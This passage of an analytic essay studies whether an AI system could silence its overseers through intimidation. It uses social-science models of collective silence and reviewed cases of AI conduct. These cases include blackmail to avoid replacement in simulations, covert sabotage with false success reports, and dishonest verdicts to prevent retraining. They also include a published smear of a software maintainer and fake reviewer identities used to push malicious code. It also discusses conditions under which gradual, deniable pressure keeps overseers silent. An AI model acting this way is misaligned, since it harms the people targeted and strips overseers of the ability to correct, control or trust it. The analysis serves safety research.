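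In an example from Granovetter, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

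If the 100 people were employees deciding whether to report a dangerous system, slightly frightening the right one would silence 98 others whom nobody had threatened. An intimidator is unlikely to know which employee that is. But a general scare that made every employee wait for one more colleague to report first would leave nobody willing to start, so no one would report.

The reporting condition may explain where thresholds come from. In the starting example, the overseer reports as long as q, the chance of retaliation, is below 0.15. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the AI system retaliates, but it can target only one of the people who report. Her own risk is then 0.4 if she reports alone, 0.2 with one companion and about 0.13 with two, so her threshold is two. If the system could retaliate against everyone at once, her risk would stay at 0.4 however many people joined her, and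 she would report only if their support raised p, the chance of making a difference, above 0.45.

The example with 100 people is artificial, but the outcome is also fragile in Granovetter's other versions. He imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 was equally common. In 37 per cent of crowds nobody would riot first, and in another 14 per cent one person would riot but nobody would join. He also simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to their friends than to strangers. Inaction was more stable than action, at least in this example. The influence of friends often stopped the full riot, but the crowd with one rioter rarely grew beyond five or ten rioters.

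### Small teams and whole professions

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. They sometimes act before enough others have joined, and sometimes hold back after enough have. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little of this randomness to Granovetter's model. They drew simulated crowds of 100 from a population in which thresholds averaged 25. Only a quarter of the crowds mobilised fully without randomness, but all of them did with it, because when no one else's threshold had been met, somebody eventually acted anyway and participation kept spreading. In groups of ten, though, randomness made the outcome only slightly more predictable.

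Many safety teams are closer to ten people than to 100. Suppose that each person in a profession has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before they will, and that thresholds from 0 to 9 are equally common. A randomly chosen team of ten then has a 35 per cent chance of containing nobody who would speak first. If intimidation deters half of the people who would have spoken first, that chance rises to 60 per cent, even though it has deterred only one person in 20 across the profession.

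A profession of 1,000 people might seem safer only if its members can see what the others do. If confidentiality agreements stop them from discussing their work with outsiders, they may act like 100 separate teams. In the same example, about 40 of those teams would still include someone willing to speak first. Many independent teams watching the same system are therefore much harder to silence than one team, provided that a single report is enough to get a response.

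If one report is enough, each member of a team may also hold back in the hope that a colleague will take the time to write it. This is a free-rider problem, in which people wait because they expect others to act, not because they fear acting alone. An organisation can solve it by making one person responsible for the report, but that also gives an intimidator a single person to target.

### Private and public opinions

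An organisation may not realise that its staff are holding back. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the term "preference falsification" for when people express a different preference in public than they would in a secret ballot. In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one voice among millions hardly matters. The larger the opposition seems, the more attractive it is to join, so a government that most people privately dislike can look secure until a minor event prompts people to start switching sides.

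Kuran's main example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, the US Central Intelligence Agency judged the Shah's position to be very secure, but he went into exile 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

The theory is better at explaining such surprises than at predicting them. Before a revolution, people who are content look much like people who are hiding their discontent. Afterwards, those who switched sides late have a reason to claim they had always opposed the old government.

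An executive who asks a meeting whether anyone objects to keeping an AI system running hears only the views people are willing to state publicly, and each person who stays silent makes it harder for the next to object. A member of a ten-person team has more influence than one citizen among millions, so she has more reason to be honest, but everyone in the room will also know if she objects.

### The spiral of silence

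*The Spiral of Silence* (Noelle-Neumann, 1974) argues that people watch which opinions are gaining ground, and that those who think theirs is losing ground say less because they fear isolation. Their opinion then seems rarer than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking.

She asked West Germans to imagine passengers on a long train journey discussing a controversial subject. Among people who expected the country to become socialist, 53 per cent of those who welcomed the prospect said they would join a conversation about it, compared with 28 per cent of those who thought it dangerous. The worried group was larger, but a traveller would have heard less from it. The difference remained among people interested in politics. However, younger people were more talkative in her surveys and may also have been more likely to welcome socialism, so fear of isolation may not explain the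 whole difference.

The average effect in later research is small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others share one's opinion and expressing it. In a group where half the people think they are in the majority and half speak up, this would mean that 55 per cent of those who think they are in the majority speak up, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. The correlation was 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly, which in the same example would mean 67 per cent compared with 33 per cent. Close colleagues may be more like friends than strangers, so the larger figure could be a better guide to how a safety team would behave.

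In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed 108 active members of political communities on Reddit. Those who thought they were in the minority on a topic stayed silent 72.6 per cent of the time, and were about half as likely to post their opinion as those who thought they were in the majority. People were more willing to post in communities they saw as inclusive, and this effect was stronger among those who felt outnumbered.

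A single survey can show that people are silent but not that their silence is spreading. According to Matthes, in *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence*, few studies have tested the theory's claim that silence spreads. He used a survey that asked the same people about unemployment three times, and the results supported the claim.

Noelle-Neumann also found a small minority that did not fall silent. West Germans who opposed their country's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw were at least as willing to talk as the majority. She suggested that a long dispute can reduce a minority to a "hard core" that is used to isolation. A safety team might have a member like this, who objects to every release. Her threshold is zero, but if her colleagues have learned to ignore her, her objections won't encourage anyone else to speak.

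### Doubts that everyone shares

A team can stay silent even if all its members have the same doubt. Suppose that each of five evaluators thinks a system is unsafe, but would say so only if she were sure that the other four would too. Nobody will speak first. They could all speak at once, but only if they knew enough about each other's doubts and willingness to speak.

Chwe (2001) argues in *Rational Ritual* that people need common knowledge to act together. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the five evaluators each confide in their manager, the manager learns that all of them are worried, but each evaluator still knows only about herself. The manager could write to each of them privately to say that the others agree, but none of them could be sure that the others had received the same message. If they all voice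 their doubts in one meeting, each of them can see that the others have heard the same thing. Chwe compares this to the difference between copying people into an email openly and blind-copying them.

People can be badly wrong about what others think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area did.

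Some experimental evidence suggests that a message has more effect when people hear it publicly. CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University, describes a study in which Arias tested whether a radio soap opera could change attitudes to violence against women. It had no significant effect on people who heard it alone at home, but it did affect people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. This fits Chwe's theory, although people who listened together could also discuss what they heard, and the discussion might have changed their minds.

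Chwe's example of bread in Egypt shows how a government can avoid creating common knowledge. In 1977, President Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of a loaf, which had been constant for years, and major riots followed. Since then, the government has gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. A higher price would have been obvious to everyone, but a customer who noticed that her own loaf had changed couldn't tell how many others had noticed.

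An AI agent that acquired new permissions one at a time might cause little protest, especially if a different reviewer saw each change. Even a well-behaved agent could weaken a team's common knowledge by writing each member a separate summary of the week's problems, because nobody would know what the others had read. An organisation can avoid this by giving the whole team the same summary to discuss together.

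### Punishing critics in Saudi Arabia

Sometimes intimidation creates more opposition than it suppresses. *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) examines what happened on Twitter after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known people for criticising the government online. Police detained one of them, Loujain al-Hathloul, in 2014 after she live-tweeted her attempt to drive into the country in defiance of its ban on women driving. Pan and Siegel analysed more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017, along with Google search data.

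Imprisonment deterred its direct targets, who tweeted less, criticised the state less and stopped calling for reform after their release. But their followers became more critical of the monarchy and called more often for political change, including a change of regime. The imprisonments did not deter other prominent critics.

The study covered only widely reported arrests, so it is not evidence about quieter kinds of intimidation. Pan and Siegel also expect repression to backfire mainly where it doesn't change how observers judge their own risk. An ordinary Twitter user could reasonably think the police were interested only in famous people. The colleagues of a safety evaluator who suffers retaliation have less reason to feel safe, because they do the same job.

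An angry public also can't always replace the person who has gone quiet. If an evaluator was one of three people with access to a log, thousands of supporters can't read it for her. They can help only by pressing someone who can, such as her employer or a regulator.

### Blocking Instagram in China

Censorship can backfire even when people are not angry about it. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that after China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, millions of people got virtual private networks to reach the site through computers abroad. The same software gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and political Wikipedia pages that China had already blocked.

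According to a summary of the study by Lantern, which develops software for getting round censorship, about 53 per cent of active Instagram users kept using it after the block, and the number of new Twitter accounts in mainland China rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block. The new users at first mostly followed accounts about entertainment or sport, but within two days they were discussing Hong Kong politics at about the same rate as established users.

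Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They distinguish it from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. The block reduced Instagram use, but many people who got round it also gained access to other forbidden material. Hobbs and Roberts think the effect is most likely when censorship is sudden and affects something people use habitually and can't easily replace. They don't claim that censorship usually fails.

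Something similar could happen if an AI system cut off its reviewers' access to a log they used every day. They would look for another source of the same information, and might find records they had never had a reason to read. They would probably try less hard to replace a log they rarely opened.

### What makes backfire more likely

Research has not found a general rule for how repression affects dissent. Pan and Siegel note that dissent consistently leads governments to use more repression, but that the effect of repression on dissent varies widely, depending on factors such as how committed people are, whether their protest is violent and how long researchers follow them. Hobbs and Roberts report that, in most research, censorship reduces access to information. Studies may overstate how often intimidation backfires, because researchers can more easily find a public outcry than a report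 that nobody wrote.

The cases above still suggest some conditions that matter.

| Condition | Backfire is more likely when | Silence is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | People suddenly lose something they use, like Instagram | The change is gradual, like Egypt's shrinking loaves |
| Visibility | Everyone hears about it, like the Saudi arrests | People can't tell how many others have noticed |
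| Source | Everyone knows who is responsible | The harm could be an accident or someone else's work |
| Target | The public knows and likes the person | Few people have heard of the person |
| Risk to observers | They think that they are safe | They think that they could be next |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Neither Hobbs and Roberts nor Pan and Siegel compared popular targets with unpopular ones, or harm from a known source with harm from an unknown one. Some evidence suggests that vagueness produces silence. Hobbs and Roberts cite research showing that Chinese journalists who are unsure what the government forbids may censor themselves to avoid the risk.

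An open threat from an AI system would meet several of the conditions for backfire. It would also give overseers evidence against the system, which is the attribution dilemma. Gradual, deniable pressure avoids both problems, but only while the people affected don't tell each other what has happened to them. Three reviewers who each blame bad luck for their recent troubles may question that explanation after talking to each other. If many of their colleagues have also been hiding doubts, the silence could end quickly, as Kuran's theory predicts.

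What happens to the first person to speak may matter most. In the crowd where only one of 100 people acts, suppose that an attack on that person angers one onlooker so much that she will now join in once one person is acting, instead of two. If the first person stands firm, the onlooker joins in and the other 98 follow, but if the first person gives up, the onlooker has nobody to join and everyone stays silent. An organisation that helps the first target of intimidation to hold out therefore also helps everyone who is waiting to see what happens to that person.

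## What AI systems have done to people who stood in their way

The direct evidence of how AI systems treat people who stand in their way comes mainly from simulated office scenarios from 2025 and 2026 and a few real events in 2026. The best documented of these events are an attack on a software maintainer and a government test that spilled onto the open internet. Only some of the cases involve threats. AI systems can also deceive the person in their way, and newer models seem to do that more readily than they make threats.

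### The blackmail experiment

In its 2025 study, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. Alex learned from the company's email that the firm was moving away from that goal, that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would wipe Alex that afternoon and install a system with the opposite goals, and that Johnson was having an affair. Alex could send email without anyone's approval.

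Anthropic ran this version 100 times with each model. It then ran another in which Alex had no assigned goal and the replacement system shared its priorities, so that the only thing left to object to was the replacement itself. These are the blackmail rates for five leading models of the time:

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
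| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |

Models differed in how often they resorted to blackmail. GPT-4o did so in 15 per cent of runs of the main version, and Llama 4 Maverick did so only after Anthropic made a small addition to the prompt. When Anthropic removed both the plan to replace the model and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so finding a secret was not enough to cause blackmail. Anthropic also tested a conflict of goals without any threat to the model, this time by having a supposed rival company ask for confidential documents. Every model leaked them at least some of the time.

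The percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary email assistant would blackmail someone, because Anthropic arranged the story so that nothing else seemed likely to work. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. More worryingly, a plain instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage only reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

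Claude Opus 4 ended its threat with an assurance: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." This was compellence, because the wipe was already scheduled and the model was demanding that Johnson cancel it by a deadline. If Johnson had still been deciding whether to order the wipe, the same threat would have been deterrence.

In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed its options and noted that blackmail "might backfire and leaves evidence". It then wrote Johnson a vaguer message about his "personal considerations". This illustrates the attribution dilemma, since a hint gives investigators less evidence but its target may not understand it.

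Some models revealed Johnson's affair without first making a threat. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told his wife in an email that posed as an automated security alert, and in another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company. This was sabotage rather than coercion, because revealing the secret left the models with nothing to bargain with. Anthropic also tested a deliberately far-fetched scenario in which Johnson was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the call for help, which would be brute force in Schelling's terms. Seven of the ten models it reported on cancelled the call in more than half of their runs.

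The experiment measured how often models made threats. Because it had no human target, it can't show how often a real executive would have given in.

### How Claude models stopped blackmailing

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had completed this test without resorting to blackmail. In a longer account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the original behaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety exercises used to train the Claude 4 models were conversations with a user, and hardly any involved an agent acting on its own. They think that when the model faced a situation the exercises didn't cover, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character in such a story might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often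 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tried several remedies on experimental models. The first three rows below give the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), and the last row gives only the blackmail rate.

| What the extra training contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 22% | 15% |
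| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | 22% | 3%, or 1% with about three times as much text |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, and stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour did little good unless they included the reasons for it. Conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced the temptation worked as well as the best of those examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI itself wasn't tempted. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1. Models also improved somewhat faster when ordinary safety exercises included descriptions of software tools, even if the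 tools were useless for the task.

This is good evidence that training can remove the behaviour without giving the model practice on the test. The experimental models had also finished their initial training on large amounts of text before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the text can't have described it.

The scores of the released models are harder to interpret. Training for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 included scenarios similar to the test, yet Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training for Opus 4.5 and later models did not include such scenarios, so it is safer to date the improvement from Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations, and that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

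### Whether the models knew it was a test

A model might also score perfectly because it recognises the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the first model on Anthropic's list of perfect scores. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its system card (Anthropic's published safety report), in which Anthropic declined to give full results for the blackmail test and two similar ones because the model had often said that it thought it was in a test. Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency.

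In the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it judged the situation to be a test 64.8 per cent of the time and real 21.4 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave no verdict. It used blackmail in 6.5 per cent of the runs it judged to be tests and 55.1 per cent of those it judged to be real. Its overall rate was between 16 and 30 per cent, depending on what it did in the runs without a verdict. This was far below its usual rate, so raising the question seems to have improved its behaviour. Anthropic didn't treat the results as proof of what the model believed, because a model's stated reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced its answer.

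Models have become better at noticing tests since then. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports signs of test awareness in 1 to 2 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for later experimental models. Suppressing this awareness led to more covert misconduct, and adding it led to less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises the blackmail scenario as a test 95 per cent of the time and then never blackmails anyone, but does so in 10 per cent of the runs it takes to be real. It would blackmail someone in 0.5 per cent of all runs, and would have about a 60 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without blackmailing anyone.

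Models' ability to recognize the test probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Training them to give advice about ethical dilemmas does little to teach them to spot tests, yet it nearly eliminated misconduct. The most likely explanation is that newer Claude models are less inclined to blackmail, but the scenario is too well known to measure how much less.

A model that never starts misconduct may still continue it once it is under way. The UK's AI Security Institute found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. But when it tested whether models would continue sabotage already in progress, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

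### Newer models and quieter methods

There is less follow-up on other developers' models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, reran the blackmail scenario on models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. None committed blackmail. They either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. But each model had only about three runs per condition, and a model that used blackmail a third of the time would still have a 30 per cent chance of not using it in three runs. The paper concludes that a proper test would need harder, less well-known scenarios.

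*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models from six developers for new kinds of misconduct. In one simulated project, an AI agent objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job openly would only lead the team to restart it, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly whether anyone had made changes missing from the report.

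The agent deceived the project lead, who wasn't afraid of it and didn't know there was anything to stop. Among the other 11 models, only one interfered covertly, in one of 20 runs, though many blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and had developed this one partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures aren't a ranking of the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also said that it might be in a test.

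Claude models with perfect scores on blackmail tests sometimes gave false verdicts about another AI's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed those instructions. The correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6 per cent of the time when told that a "no" would train future models out of such refusals, but only 16.7 per cent of the time when told that a "yes" would do so. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about, which made this a hard case for them. Even so, an overseer who relied on those verdicts would have been misinformed without anyone putting pressure on her.

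A person can also use a model to intimidate someone else. In another of the simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. This is compellence, but the user chose the target and the demand.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh rejected a code change that an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had submitted to matplotlib. The project required every contribution to involve a person who understood the code. It had also set this task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it himself.

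The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then published a post with some made-up details that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. In a second post, the agent listed the lessons it had drawn, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". According to The Shamblog, Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of this kind outside a laboratory.

Lynch and colleagues, like Shambaugh, read the attack as compellence, an attempt to force him to accept the agent's code. If so, the agent went about it badly, because it did the damage before Shambaugh could prevent it by giving in. He also mentions no offer to take the post down if he accepted the code. The attack was better suited to frightening the next maintainer than to changing Shambaugh's mind.

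He didn't yield. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making anyway, because the speedup was too fragile and depended on the machine.

The post still did Shambaugh some harm. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post instead of to his reply or the original discussion. This is only his impression, and commenters are not typical readers. Even so, a maintainer who expected one stranger in four to believe such an accusation would have reason to worry about the next one. The news site Ars Technica made things worse by publishing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had fabricated. It later withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

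The attack gave people a reason to want the agent shut down, but nobody knew who ran it. The operator had used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator left it running for six days after the attack, and it kept submitting code to other projects during that time.

### Who decided to attack him

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent passed on comments from other developers, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to "act more professional".

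The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right, not let anyone "bully or intimidate" it, and not be an "asshole". It contained no instruction to attack people. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was, since it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

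In his last post on the case, he gave his odds on what had happened:

- 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it
- 20 per cent that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved
- 5 per cent that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI

The main evidence that the agent acted on its own is the timing. Activity data on The Shamblog show that the account worked for 59 hours without a break and the attack appeared eight hours in. One person could not easily have kept that up, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the data can't show whether the operator sent an instruction during those hours. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh thinks is unlike a troll. However, nobody can verify the operator's story, and someone who had ordered the attack would have good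 reason to blame the software.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether a person or the agent started the harassment, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is true for the next target, but the answer matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether AI systems intimidate people on their own initiative. He gives a 25 per cent chance that, in the best-known example, a person used the agent to harass someone. Even if the agent acted on its own, he couldn't tell whether the operator or the agent had written the combative lines in the file.

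### Fake reviewers in a government test

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and reached real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

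In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. The agent looked up the maintainers and invented several people, one of whom posed as an independent reviewer who approved of the code. When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, had the fake reviewer support the denial, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

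AISI says that the agent used the fake identities to pressure the maintainer, but it describes no threat to harm anyone. The agent applied pressure by making it look as if other people agreed. People who are unsure often go by what others seem to think, as Penney and Noelle-Neumann argue, so an invented colleague can make a doubtful reviewer feel outnumbered. This is deception, and it requires a different defence than a threat does. A maintainer who knows that an approving review might come from a fake account can ignore it, but a threat may be just as frightening to someone who knows where it comes from.

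The institute had made such behaviour easier. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI's security team noticed only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because nobody had set up live monitoring. AISI concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on how vigilant individual people were.

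AI agents have impersonated someone in at least one other case. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. In May, the agents began making some of their edits under the name of one of the wiki's administrators, for unknown reasons.

### Role-play, instructions and anecdotes

Some doubt that these cases reveal much about what AI systems would do on their own. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who gave the AI its task and tools. Moody calls the phrase unhelpful and anthropomorphic. Willison (2026) found the July incident "entirely unsurprising", given the settings AISI had chosen.

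*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, made a broader criticism a year earlier. It compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and read human traits into the animals' behavior. The blackmail study is less open to this criticism than most because it had control conditions and 100 runs per model, but the matplotlib case is an anecdote, even though Shambaugh documented it carefully.

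Anthropic's own explanation, that Claude fell back on stories about AI, supports the objection that the models were only playing a part. But this is not very reassuring, because an agent with an email account can send a real threat while playing a villain, and the person who receives it faces the same decision either way. The objection does affect the remedy. If models blackmail people because they are imitating fiction, better stories should help, and they did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

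Some evidence also suggests that the behaviour has causes besides the drama of the scene. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a pattern of activity inside an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that grew stronger under pressure. Anthropic labelled the pattern "desperation" and found that it made the model more likely to choose blackmail or, in a much less dramatic setting, to cheat on a coding task.

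AISI couldn't tell how far the agent in its July exercise understood that the people it dealt with were real. Anthropic looked into the same question after separate incidents in which its models attacked outside systems during tests. When it edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still went ahead.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research organisation Apollo Research, draws a more worrying conclusion from similar incidents at several companies. He told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't. He and Mitchell disagree less than it seems. Mitchell is right that people set the goals and left access open, but Hobbhahn's point is that agents then chose methods nobody had authorised, and people will keep giving agents difficult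 goals.

Nobody has reported an AI system trying to gain lasting power by keeping its overseers afraid. In the cases above, the simulated Alex was trying to stop one shutdown, MJ Rathbun was pursuing one rejected contribution, and AISI's agents were trying to solve an exercise. But in the experiments, some models, under some conditions, used a person's secrets against him to avoid replacement. A longer campaign of intimidation would need that willingness, along with much else.

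### The cases that people hear about

Shambaugh wrote about his attacker because he had refused to give in. A maintainer who accepted the code would have had little reason to tell anyone, and may have been too embarrassed to. The July incident was discovered because AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, but an ordinary user running an agent at home has no security team.

The known cases could therefore make intimidation look less effective than it is. Suppose AI agents put pressure on 100 people and half of them give in. If 80 per cent of those who resist speak publicly about it, but only 10 per cent of those who give in do, the public will hear of 40 failures and five successes. Nearly nine in ten known attempts will have failed, although half of all attempts worked. Attempts would also seem rarer than they are, because many people would not report them. Matias, who asked in November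 for examples of harassment by AI agents, expects both deliberate and unintended cases to increase. Anyone who collects such cases will need to ask maintainers and reviewers in confidence about the times they gave in.

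## Whether deterrence could secure lasting power

An AI system that silences one reviewer for a week has gained very little. To gain lasting power through deterrence, a system would need five things to be true:

1. It has ends that its overseers would block.
2. It can impose costs on them, or lead them to expect costs.
3. Enough of them hold back.
4. Their silence lasts until the system has gained resources or become costly to remove.
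5. Its position then sustains itself, even if people later want the system gone.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 3 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree a lot about the conclusion.

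### Motive and means

Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* covers keeping power as well as gaining it. One of his examples is an AI system that resists people's efforts to remove its influence over an electrical grid. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect such resistance. People would probably use their power to disable or correct a misaligned system, so the system has an incentive to take that power away.

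This incentive matters only to a system that cares about the future. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that earns a steady reward until people shut it down, but can give up some reward once to escape their control for good. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent at each step, and the system values a reward 1 per cent less for each step of delay. Staying under control is then worth about 50 steps' reward, and escaping is worth 99 minus the reward given up. If the system instead values rewards 10 per cent less per step, staying is worth 9.2 and escaping at most 9, so it has no reason to escape even if it gives up nothing to do so. An agent that only wants to finish today's task is more like this second system.

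Anthropic's blackmail tests are evidence that some models would act against people to avoid replacement, at least in a simulation. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability. None of the studies gave strong reason to think its results would carry over to real use, and all tested models from mid-2025 or earlier. There is fair evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue short-lived goals against people's wishes, but little evidence that they have goals lasting for years.

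No known AI system has made a threat that would remain credible after the system was shut down. There is much better evidence that AI systems can harm people. One agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, and other agents have identified pseudonymous people for a few dollars each. An organisation can reduce this danger by keeping agents away from staff's private messages and requiring a person to approve anything the agents publish. Even with these limits, an overseer may fear an agent that has never harmed anyone.

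### Silence that lasts

An AI would have to deter every overseer if any one of them could get it stopped, but might need to deter only one if a report had to pass through several people in turn. Research on human attackers suggests that intimidation usually silences some targets but not all. An AI could probably silence a whole group only if the group were very small or if fear spread from person to person.

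Some insiders speak up despite the pressures of their industry. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that a colleague who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him. Coxon was criticising two companies rather than defying a threat from an AI system, so his case is only indirect evidence of how overseers would respond to such a threat. Nobody has measured how many would hold back.

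Even a frightened group may not stay silent for long. Suppose ten people know enough to raise the alarm, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any month. The chance that all ten stay silent for a year is about 9 per cent. If only two people know, the chance is about 62 per cent.

Speaking up also has to lead to action. If only one report in four does, the chance that none of the ten people prompts any action within a year rises from 9 to 55 per cent. An organisation that ignores most reports can therefore give a system nearly as much time as one with very few overseers. The example treats each person's decision to speak up as independent, but a year of silence is more likely if people are more willing to speak up when others do.

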